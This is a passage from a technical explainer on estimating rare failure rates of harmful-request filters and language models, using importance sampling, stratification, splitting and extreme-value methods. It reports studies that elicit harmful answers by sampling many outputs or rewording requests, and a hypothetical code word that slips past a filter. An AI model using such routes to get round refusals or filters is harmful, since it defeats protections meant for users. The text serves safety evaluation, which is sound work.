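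All three standard errors are larger than the true total of 50. When the team labels all the suspicious requests, there is a 99% chance that the sample of the rest contains no misses and the estimate is 40. In the other 1% of cases, the sample almost always contains one miss, which stands for about 1,000 requests, and the estimate is about 1,040. The estimates average 50 over many repetitions, but no single estimate is close to that.

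If the samples from all strata are clean, the 95% upper bound on the overall error rate is

3 × the largest value of qₖ/nₖ

If a stratified test finds no errors, a 95% upper bound on the overall error rate is three times the largest ratio Wₖ/nₖ, where Wₖ is stratum k's share of the inputs and nₖ is the number of labels it receives. The probability of finding no errors is at most exp(−Σ nₖeₖ), where eₖ is the error rate in stratum k, and this is below 5% whenever the overall error rate exceeds the bound. Proportional allocation of n labels makes every ratio equal to 1/n, which gives the usual bound of 3/n. Any other allocation loosens the bound because at least one stratum gets less than its proportional share of the labels. The allocation that gives the most precise estimate is therefore usually not the one that gives the tightest bound when the test finds no errors.

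### Importance sampling

Instead of using a few strata, the evaluator can give every case its own probability of being drawn. Let p(x) be the probability of case x under ordinary random sampling, which is 1/N for a pool of N cases. Let z(x) be 1 if the classifier is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. The error rate is the sum of p(x)z(x) over the pool. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution g(x) doesn't change it:

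e = Σ g(x) · [p(x)/g(x)] · z(x)

The right-hand side is the average of z(x)p(x)/g(x) for cases drawn from g. The evaluator can therefore draw n cases from g, called the proposal distribution, label them, and calculate

ê = (1/n) Σ z(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

The estimate weights each error by the ratio p(x)/g(x), called the importance weight, so an error that the proposal makes ten times as likely counts as a tenth of an error. The estimate is right on average if every error has some chance of being drawn. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a set of methods for testing neural networks, includes the same formula under its name from survey statistics, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator.

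The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · [ Σ z(x)p(x)²/g(x) − e² ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least e². It equals e² when g(x) is proportional to z(x)p(x), so the best proposal draws only errors. Every draw then has weight e, so a single draw gives the exact error rate. But building this proposal requires knowing which cases are errors, and calculating the weight requires knowing e.

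In practice, the evaluator has at most an estimate r(x) of the probability that case x is an error. Replacing z(x) with r(x) in the sum and minimizing the result gives a proposal proportional to p(x)√r(x). In the running example, each suspicious request is 4,000 times as likely to be a miss as each of the others, so the evaluator draws it √4,000 ≈ 63 times as often. This divides the labels almost the same way as Neyman allocation.

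Drawing cases in proportion to r(x) itself gives an estimate no more precise than random sampling does, because the sum is then e and the variance is again e(1 − e)/n. This is true even though 20,000 draws from the filter's traffic would find about 64 misses (counting repeats) under this proposal, compared with 0.1 under random sampling. The ten scattered misses are a fifth of the total, but they now get only a fifth of the draws, and each one found has a weight of about five.

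Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, saw a similar pattern when they tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on three sets of film reviews. With 200 labels, random sampling found 17 to 22 errors on average. Sampling in proportion to the model's lack of confidence found 75 to 85, and stratified sampling based on confidence found 70 to 79. Yet random sampling was among the most accurate ways to estimate the error rate, and the stratified method was often the least accurate. This is probably because the stratified method, taken from DeepSample, gives more labels to strata where confidence varies more, so a large group of uniformly confident predictions gets few labels even if some of them are wrong.

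### Errors that the proposal makes too rare

Suppose the team takes 99% of its draws from the 10,000 suspicious requests and spreads the other 1% over the rest. Each of the ten scattered misses is about 100 times less likely to be drawn than in a random sample, so it has a weight of about 100.

In 20,000 draws with replacement, the team expects to draw a suspicious miss about 79 times. Each such draw counts as half a miss, so the estimate is about 40, with a 95% interval of roughly 31 to 49. The true total is 50. Only one sample of this size in 5,000 contains any of the scattered misses. When one does, the draw that found the scattered miss counts as about 50,000 misses, 1,000 times the true total.

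These rare jumps keep the estimate right on average, but they also raise its true standard error to about 700. From a typical sample, the team calculates a standard error of about 4.5, because the sample doesn't include the cases responsible for most of the variance. At first, more draws from the same proposal would make the wrong interval narrower. The team would need about 70 million draws to have even a 50% chance of drawing one scattered miss.

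Mixing the proposal with random sampling is a simple protection. If half of the draws are random, no weight can exceed two. When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper bound is three times the largest weight, divided by n. This gives about 3,000 misses for the mixture and 150,000 for the proposal with a maximum weight of 100. The largest weight is the maximum over all cases in the pool, including those the evaluator never drew. Evaluators who generate test inputs instead of taking them from a fixed pool can also learn a proposal, but it may likewise neglect some kinds of error.

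### Importance sampling within strata

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine stratified sampling with importance sampling. They divide the pool into strata, give each its proportional share of the labels, and use importance sampling to choose cases within each stratum. Every stratum therefore gets its share even if the proposal distribution is poor, although some cases within a stratum can still be sampled too rarely.

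They tested the combination on six datasets with known labels, imitating an evaluator who sees only a small sample. The table shows each method's efficiency, which is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by the mean squared error of the method. An efficiency of 9 means that random sampling would need roughly nine times as many labels to match the method's accuracy.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
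|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (a smaller set) | 3.78% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

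On MNIST, the typical error of an estimate from 100 labels fell from about 1 percentage point to 0.33. The original error was as large as the error rate being estimated. Importance sampling accounted for nearly all of this gain, and the further improvement from adding strata is within the uncertainty of the simulations. An adaptive method that revised its proposal as labels arrived did better, with an efficiency of 10.31, but it requires labelling in several rounds.

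The strata mattered more on the breast-cancer data. The proposal distribution matched the classifier's errors so poorly that importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, but combining it with stratification did better than either method alone.

On Digits, the combination did worse than importance sampling alone. How much worse is unclear, because the paper's appendix gives importance sampling an efficiency of 1.65 on Digits instead of 3.44. Proportional allocation can cause this, because it prevents the proposal from moving labels between strata. For the filter, it would again leave only 20 labels for the suspicious requests.

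Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also give a condition under which the combination beats importance sampling, but their proof appears to contain a mistake. It treats the average weighted result in a stratum as equal to the stratum's error rate, which is generally true only if the proposal draws from strata in proportion to their size. The estimator is still unbiased, and the experiments don't depend on the proof. But the table shows configurations selected from a larger set of trials, and a team with unlabelled data has to choose its strata and proposal without knowing which will work best. Even the lowest error rate in the table, 0.44%, is almost 900 times the filter's rate of misses among passed requests.

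### Evaluating classifiers for rare categories

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, study image classifiers for categories that make up at most 0.1% of the data. They estimate the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of positive cases that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses.

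The best proposal for F1 depends on the probability that each image belongs to the category. Raw classifier scores are often poor estimates of this probability, so the method labels ten images, uses them to learn how scores translate into probabilities, and updates the proposal. It then repeats these steps, doubling the batch size each time. In tests on large image collections, it matched the accuracy of competing methods with up to a tenth of the labels. With 100 labels, the variance of its F1 estimate could be as low as 0.005, a standard error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

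A common alternative is to label only the highest-scoring images. On the largest collection, with over a million images, this did poorly because it missed positive images with lower scores. On a smaller collection, it overestimated F1 when there were few labels.

Poms and colleagues' own method has a milder form of the same problem. To avoid labeling obvious negatives, it draws only from the top of the ranking. For the first batch, that range contains six times as many cases as the classifier flags, and it grows with each batch. They acknowledge that this can undersample misses, but found that the lower variance outweighed the bias.

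That trade-off is reasonable for estimating F1 but less so for counting the filter's misses. The filter flags about 6,000 requests a day, so the first batch would come from the top 36,000. After five batches and about 310 labels, the range would still cover only about 1% of traffic. If the ten scattered misses are outside that range, the filter appears to catch 96% of harmful requests instead of 95%, which hardly affects F1. But the estimated number of misses falls from 50 to 40, and importance weights can't correct for cases that had no chance of being drawn.

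An evaluator can reuse the weighted labels for other classifiers, because the weights depend only on how the cases were drawn. Poms and colleagues used the images chosen for each of three models to evaluate the other two. The resulting estimates had at most twice the mean squared error of estimates from images chosen for the model being evaluated. But the three models were trained for the same task, and the increase in error could be much larger for a new filter that fails on requests the old proposal rarely drew.

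### Combining human and model labels

All the methods so far estimate the error rate from human labels alone. Model-assisted estimation also uses predicted labels for the rest of the pool. The prediction-powered inference described earlier, which uses the judge's labels to correct the error rate in the human-labelled sample, belongs to this family. For a large pool, the weight λ on that correction that minimizes the variance is

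λ = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F)

where Y is 1 if a person marks the output as an error, and F is the judge's label or score.

According to Fogliato and colleagues, prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 is the same as the difference estimator from survey statistics when used to estimate an average. They found that it could be substantially less precise than an estimate that ignores the predictions if the predictions were uncalibrated, but that calibrating them removed this problem.

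Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply the correction separately in each stratum:

ê = Σ qₖ · [ human-labelled error rateₖ + λₖ × (flag rate in all of stratum k − flag rate in its sample) ]

Each stratum can have its own λₖ, so the estimate can, for example, give the judge a lot of weight on simple factual questions and little weight on open-ended ones. The best allocation of human labels follows Neyman's rule, but uses the variation in Y − λₖF instead of Y. Fisch and colleagues estimate this variation from the judge's confidence.

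*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives the exact variance of a similar estimator and shows when stratification helps. With proportional allocation, it helps when the judge's average mistake differs between strata. For instance, if a judge overestimates errors in English requests and underestimates them in Portuguese ones, dividing the sample by language prevents a chance surplus of one language from distorting the correction. Dividing the sample into groups where the judge makes the same average mistake doesn't help, even if the groups' error rates differ.

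In one of Fisch and colleagues' tests, people had rated whether summaries were fully supported by their source documents. When the method stratified by the judge's score, 300 human ratings gave an interval about as narrow as 600 would have given without the judge. The stratified method also beat the unstratified version on most of their datasets. But they didn't compare it with stratified sampling that used human labels alone, so some of the saving may come from the strata rather than from the model-assisted correction. Fogliato and colleagues found that adding such a correction made almost no difference once they had stratified by predicted accuracy.

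### Why these intervals fail when errors are few

The usual intervals for prediction-powered inference rely on a normal approximation, so they only approach their stated coverage as the sample grows. Fisch and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest other methods when small-sample performance is important. They checked coverage in simulations with normally distributed outcomes, which are very different from the mostly zeros and occasional ones that rare errors produce.

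If the filter's team labels 20,000 randomly chosen requests that the filter passed, it has a 90% chance of finding no misses. Y is then zero for every case the team labelled, so its covariance with the judge's labels is zero, which makes the estimated λ zero too. Even if the judge has labelled all ten million requests, the 95% interval contains only zero, as any normal-approximation interval does when a test finds no errors.

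Fixing λ at 1 doesn't solve this. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, random variation in its flags gives the estimated number of misses a standard error of about 7,000. The 95% interval is then about ±14,000 and often includes negative totals, while the exact bound from the human labels alone is 1,500.

Stratification can make the problem worse by dividing the few errors among more samples. If a test is expected to find one error in each of ten strata, then on average it will find none in between three and four of them. Each of these strata has an estimated λₖ of zero and adds nothing to the calculated standard error, as if the evaluator knew that it contained no errors. Borrowing information from other strata can reduce this problem, but only if their error rates are similar. Without that assumption, an evaluator who needs a guarantee has to use exact bounds based on the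 human labels, and can use the judge's labels only to decide which cases people should check.

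## Generating rare failures by simulation

The sampling designs so far reduce the number of labels needed, because a person has to check every case. In some tests, a program can both write the inputs and check the answers. For instance, a program that generates an arithmetic problem can also compute the solution. The filter's team could write templates for harmful requests, with slots for the topic, language and phrasing. If every way of filling the slots gives a harmful request, every request that gets through is a miss, and nobody has to label it. The number of test cases is then limited by the computation needed to run the classifier. But the resulting error rate applies to the generator's distribution, which may differ a lot from real traffic.

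### The cross-entropy method

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that makes failures more likely. The cross-entropy method fits one to the failures already found. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used it on arithmetic word problems. They wrote nine templates, each with slots for names, objects and numbers that could be filled in roughly 100,000 ways, and tested three small language models. Each model answered a problem several times, and the problem counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

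The proposal starts by giving every value of a slot the same probability. In each round, the evaluator draws between 500 and 100,000 problems from the current proposal, runs the model and keeps the failures. For each slot, the evaluator calculates what share of the failures had each value, counting every failure by its importance weight. The new probability of a value is

0.1 × (its weighted share of the failures) + 0.9 × (its old probability)

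A round without failures leaves the proposal unchanged. After ten rounds, the evaluator mixes the proposal with 10–50% uniform sampling to limit the weights, and uses the mixture for the final estimate. Among proposals that fill each slot independently, the weighted shares give the one closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the ideal proposal, which draws only failures.

This works well if failures cluster, and in these tests they often did. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had the fraction 2/7 in one slot. That slot has 31 possible values, so 2/7 starts with a probability of 3.2%. If every round finds enough failures to measure the 82% accurately, the probability rises to 11% after one round and about 55% after ten. On another template, 86% of the failures of a Qwen model involved a recipe with one cup of water, and the model kept converting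 cups to teaspoons unnecessarily. On a third, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the number 35 in one slot, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim and colleagues measure the saving as the number of problems that uniform sampling needs, divided by the number that the learned proposal needs for an equally narrow interval. This ratio ranged from about 1 (no saving) to 156. The 156 is an outlier from Gemini on the template with the number 35, and no other combination of model and template had a ratio above about 17.

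Even for that combination, the saving depended on how many answers the model gave per problem before the vote. It was 1.06 with four answers, 2.75 with eight and 156 with sixteen. Voting over more answers removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that the model makes nearly every time, which are the ones that cluster. A deployed model usually answers once, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective for single answers.

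The savings are also somewhat optimistic because of how the settings were chosen. The paper reports results only for settings whose 99% intervals contained the true failure rate in 98 to 100 of 100 repetitions, and its savings come from the most efficient of these. An evaluator who needs the method can't choose settings this way, because it requires the true rate, which was known here because every problem had already been run.

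The estimates separate models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, with votes of 16, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen.

### Errors too rare to start from

Kim and colleagues left out nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because they found no failures in about 100,000 problems, so their estimates omit the cases where the models were most reliable. The lowest failure rate they estimated was 0.017%, an accuracy of 99.983%, which is well short of the "five nines" (99.999%) in the title.

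The exclusion matters because the cross-entropy method can't improve its proposal until it finds a failure. If the error rate is one in a million and each of the ten rounds draws 10,000 problems, there is a 90% chance that no round finds one. The proposal then stays uniform, and the evaluator has only done random sampling. If one round does find a single failure, the update favors all of that problem's values, including irrelevant ones such as the name of the person in the story. The method therefore greatly reduces the number of samples needed to measure the rate of a failure that random sampling can already find, but it helps little with finding the first one.

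It is also unclear whether one-in-a-million errors cluster as these did. Kim and colleagues expect that patterns may appear with a larger budget. That is plausible, but all their evidence for clustering comes from the combinations that failed more often.

For combinations without failures, they give an upper limit of 0.00053%, the exact 99% limit for a million votes without an error. But they drew those votes repeatedly from stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so the votes were not a million independent tests. With one fresh vote per problem, the limit would be 0.0053%, ten times higher.

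The usual form of the cross-entropy method avoids this problem by giving every draw a score. Each round, it learns from the highest-scoring draws, even if none is a failure, and raises the threshold. Kim and colleagues had only right and wrong votes to learn from. With a score, the evaluator can also use multilevel splitting, which doesn't require a formula for the proposal.

### Multilevel splitting

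Multilevel splitting, which engineers also know as subset simulation, breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It requires a score s that increases as an input gets closer to failure. For a classifier, this can be the margin by which the best wrong answer outscores the right one, so that failures are the inputs with a score of at least 0. With increasing thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to the failure threshold, the failure probability is

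P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃, given s ≥ L₂) × …

If the failure has a probability of 1 in a million, six steps of 1 in 10 are enough. The evaluator draws 1,000 random inputs, sets the first threshold so that 100 of them pass, and discards the rest. The evaluator then copies the 100 survivors to bring the population back to 1,000, makes small random changes to each copy, and rejects any change that takes the score below the threshold. A second acceptance rule, Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the inputs above the threshold in the same proportions as in the original distribution. The 100 highest-scoring inputs in the new population set the second threshold, and the process repeats.

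If the inputs in each step were independent, the relative variance of a step would be 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Over six steps this would add up to about 0.054, so the relative standard error would be about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that precision.

The method takes more than 6,000 runs (six populations of 1,000), because every proposed change requires another run. With 20 changes per copy, the five rounds of copying take 100,000 runs. Copies that haven't moved far from each other also carry less information than independent inputs, just as reworded versions of the same request do in an ordinary test, so the error is usually above 23%. The method can still take far fewer runs than an ordinary test.

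*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to image classifiers. It estimated the probability that a classifier mislabels an image when random noise is added, using the margin as the score. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns a similar procedure into a hypothesis test of whether the failure probability is below a chosen limit, with guarantees that hold for finite samples. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), by the same three researchers, uses the network's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the score. This takes fewer runs, but the evaluator needs access to the network's internals.

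Text is harder to search this way because words don't change by small amounts. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore apply splitting to a language model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. They fit a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then search that distribution for activations that lead to a chosen rare output. The result is a probability under the fitted distribution, so it is wrong if the fit is poor in the tails. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to poor fit there. The search can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

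### When the score doesn't lead to the failure

Splitting depends on inputs near a failure scoring higher than other inputs. Suppose the filter has two kinds of miss, with a combined probability of 1 in a million on the team's generated requests. Misses caused by heavy slang have a probability of 0.2 in a million, and the score rises with the amount of slang. The other 0.8 in a million comes from a code word that gets any request through. A request with almost the right word has an ordinary score, so the scores don't guide the search towards the code word.

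The chance that at least one of the 1,000 starting requests contains the code word is only 0.08%. In almost all the remaining runs, the population moves towards slang and the estimate is about 0.2 in a million, a fifth of the true value. Repeating the procedure doesn't reveal the problem, because the estimates agree with each other.

About one run in 1,250 does start with a request that contains the code word. That request passes every threshold, and its copies fill the population within three steps, so the run's estimate is around 1 in 1,000. Like the rare large weights in importance sampling, these runs keep the estimate correct on average across runs.

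A score with only two values doesn't help either. If a judge only labels outputs as harmful or harmless, all harmless outputs tie, so there are no intermediate thresholds and splitting becomes plain random sampling.

### Low-probability estimation in language models

Wu and Hilton compared several ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight formally defined input distributions, such as random Python code or Spanish words, in which each token is independent of the others. For each distribution, they picked up to 256 output tokens that the model ranks first on between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 inputs. They calculated reference values from roughly 4.3 billion random inputs per setting. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times per estimate, which is too few for plain sampling.

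Two of the methods use importance sampling. One changes the probability of each input token separately, according to how much the token raises the score of the target output on average. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other two methods estimate the failure rate without searching for failures. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculates the probability that the gap reaches zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 runs give 4.3 billion artificial activations. This works if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may still be dependent. When Wu and Hilton gave this method many more samples, its accuracy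 levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the error came from assuming independence.

They scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where q is the true probability and p the estimate. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate that is nearly 4 times too low, or 11 times too high, has a loss of 1.5. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

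| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best. The random walk had an advantage on the largest model, probably because tokens interact more in that model. But even the best losses correspond to errors of several times the true probability. The tests are also narrow, since real prompts don't consist of independent tokens and most harmful behaviour takes more than one token.

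Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't search for failures, because some failures are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that code as zero. But treating the codes as random gives a good estimate, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

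### Scoring estimates that are often zero

Importance sampling also estimated a probability of zero for many of the rarest tokens, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, using the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator with a real system wouldn't have those probabilities, so the table shows each method's results after a correction that isn't available in practice.

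Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that needs no correction. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes an underestimate relative to an overestimate by the same factor. It penalizes the two about equally when α is 1.5, and underestimates more when α is higher. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss and setting it to 0 gives half the squared error. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the true probability gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate. In the average over tokens, each loss is also multiplied by q^(α−2), so that the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare outputs.

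Which activation method performed best depended on α. With α = 1.5, splitting had a lower loss than all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat splitting because Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate. An evaluator who mainly fears missing a dangerous failure might therefore prefer a less accurate method that usually overestimates.

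The comparison with importance sampling depends heavily on how the loss penalizes estimates of zero. With α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3. An estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion, and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000. A few zeros can therefore determine a method's average loss. The rankings stayed the same when Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, but the loss still mostly measures how often importance sampling finds no failures.

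None of these methods gives a precise estimate for an individual token. Across tokens, the standard deviation of the error ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. Some of this spread comes from noise in the reference values. An output with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of nearly 50%. But Parulekar and Liu find that this noise is small compared with the methods' own errors.

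### Rare answers to a single request

A language model that samples its answers can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given request shows the unwanted behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied this probability with 313 harmful requests and five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, a judge model marked 1.6% of the answers as harmful. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, the judge marked at least one answer as harmful for 74% of the requests.

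The judge's mistakes could account for part of this increase. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible, but their importance-sampling estimates use the same judge, so the two methods could agree even if the judge is wrong.

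Evaluators can avoid sampling thousands of answers per request by drawing from an altered copy of the model that is more likely to give harmful answers. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the copy's probability. They choose the copy's settings with a criterion from the cross-entropy method, and keep the copy close enough to the original for these weights to remain manageable. This requires access to the original model's parameters, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

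With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Those reference estimates are unreliable for the rarest answers. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples contain no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues left requests whose samples contained none out of the comparison, so the remaining references for requests with this true probability are on average 58% too high. A reference based on a single harmful answer has a 95% interval from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the method at probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and higher, but only rough evidence at 1 in 10,000. It can't confirm the lowest estimates,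 one of which was 5 in a trillion.

Another limit of such estimates is that a low elicitation probability is evidence about only one exact wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues generated 25 ordinary rewordings of that request, the highest estimate among them was 1.5 in 1,000. A different model had an estimate of zero for the original request but gave a harmful answer to one of the rewordings in an estimated 14% of samples. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. The estimates for many wordings can serve as input for the extreme-value forecasts in the next section.

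*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk through complete answers, favoring those that a judge scores highly. This method doesn't need an altered copy of the model. The experiments measured the readability of simple stories, so they provide no direct evidence about harmful answers.

### Failure regions that the simulation never visits

An importance-sampling estimate can be far too low without any sign of a problem, as the filter's scattered misses showed. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Deep-PrAE; Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) analyses this for systems such as self-driving cars. For example, suppose an input has a standard normal distribution and the system fails above 4.5 or below −4. The upper region has a probability of 3.4 in a million and the lower one 31.7 in a million, for a total of about 35 in a million.

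An evaluator who finds the upper region first might draw from a normal distribution centred on 4.5. With 10,000 draws, the estimate will be close to 3.4 in a million, which is ten times too low, yet the calculated relative standard error will be only about 2.3%. Drawing more inputs wouldn't help, because a draw from this proposal falls below −4 with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷. The cross-entropy method can produce such a proposal if its early rounds find failures in only one region.

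Deep-PrAE addresses this with an efficiency certificate for the estimator, not the classifier. The certificate guarantees that, with a chosen confidence, the estimate will be within a chosen percentage of the true probability, and that the number of runs needed grows only slowly as the failure gets rarer. This is hard to guarantee when the failure regions are unknown, so Arief and colleagues relax the certificate to cover only underestimation. The estimate may be too high, but it is unlikely to be much too low.

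They achieve this by treating everything they can't show to be safe as a failure. They assume that increasing any input can never turn a failure into a safe outcome, so if a simulated run is safe, every run whose inputs are all equal or lower is safe too. A neural network learns a boundary around the remaining region, and an optimizer finds the region's locally most likely points. The proposal distribution covers all of these points, so it can't overlook a region just because no early run failed there.

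However, the estimate covers a region larger than the true failure region, possibly much larger if there are few early runs. The assumption is reasonable for some physical systems, where a higher speed or a shorter distance makes a crash more likely. It has no obvious equivalent for the wording of a request, where a feature such as the filter's code word has no position on a scale from safe to dangerous.

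Mixing uniform draws into the proposal, as Kim and colleagues do, gives weaker protection but doesn't need this assumption. Suppose 100,000 of a million draws are uniform and the rest all miss some failure region. If the uniform draws miss it too, the region could still have a probability of up to 0.003%, at 95% confidence. Kim and colleagues' lowest estimate, which used such a mixture, was 0.0170% with a margin of 0.0012%, so an unseen region could add more than twice the margin. They could rule this out because they had already run every problem, which an evaluator who relies on simulation usually can't do.

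## Extrapolating to failures the test did not contain

If a classifier makes no errors on n test cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, no matter how close its scores were to the threshold. Suppose two filters flag every request that scores 0.5 or more, and both catch all 1,000 harmful requests in a test. The first filter's lowest score on those requests is 0.93, while 40 of the second filter's scores are between 0.50 and 0.55. The upper bound on the miss rate is 0.3% for both, but the second filter seems much more likely to miss some of the next 100,000 harmful requests.

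An evaluator can measure how close each case came to failing, check how quickly cases become rarer closer to failure, and extend that pattern to more cases than the test contained. This can work even if no case failed, but it requires the pattern to continue beyond the test, which the test data can't confirm.

### A score for near misses

For a language model, a natural measure of closeness is a query's elicitation probability, which can be above zero even if the model refused the query in every test run. Jones and colleagues convert this probability p into a score,

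ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37. The score rises with the probability and has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line of scores can never give a probability above 100%.

Measuring a small elicitation probability by sampling takes many samples. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would output one specific sentence containing a dangerous fact. This takes only one run per query, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities and leaves out all other wordings of the same answer.

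### The straight line in the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the amount by which values exceed a high threshold follows roughly the same family of distributions, whatever the ordinary values look like:

P(excess > t) ≈ (1 + γt/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ determines how heavy the tail is, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains. Very large values are relatively common when γ is positive, and there is a largest possible value when γ is negative. As γ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(−t/σ), an exponential tail. Estimates use only the k highest values in the sample, where k is much smaller than the sample size, because the rest provide little information about the tail.

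Jones and colleagues assume that γ is zero for elicitation scores. Statisticians call this the Gumbel case, so the method is called the Gumbel-tail method. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm is then a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

To fit the line, the evaluator ranks the m test queries by score, assigns the i-th highest a share of i/(m + 1), and runs an ordinary least-squares regression on the ten highest. The score that one query in n exceeds is the point where S = 1/n, so

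ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Each tenfold increase in n divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) and the 1-in-1,000 query has 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 2.67, or a probability of about 0.2%, for the 1-in-10,000 query. Dividing once more gives 1.78, or about 1.7%, for the 1-in-100,000 query.

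The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a probability of 3 in 10,000 instead, the forecast would be about 6%, and at 3 in 100,000 it would be about 0.3%.

The line can answer several questions about a deployment. One is how risky the worst of n queries will be, as in the calculation above. Another is how often a query will have an elicitation probability above some limit. In the example, the line reaches 50% at about one query in 2.4 billion. The evaluator can also calculate the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once, which is

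1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For 100,000 queries in the example, this is about 12% if the linear trend continues that far. That is well above the 1.7% for the typical worst query, because many small risks add up and some sets of 100,000 queries contain one that is much riskier than usual. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would have only about a 0.1% chance of containing a failure.

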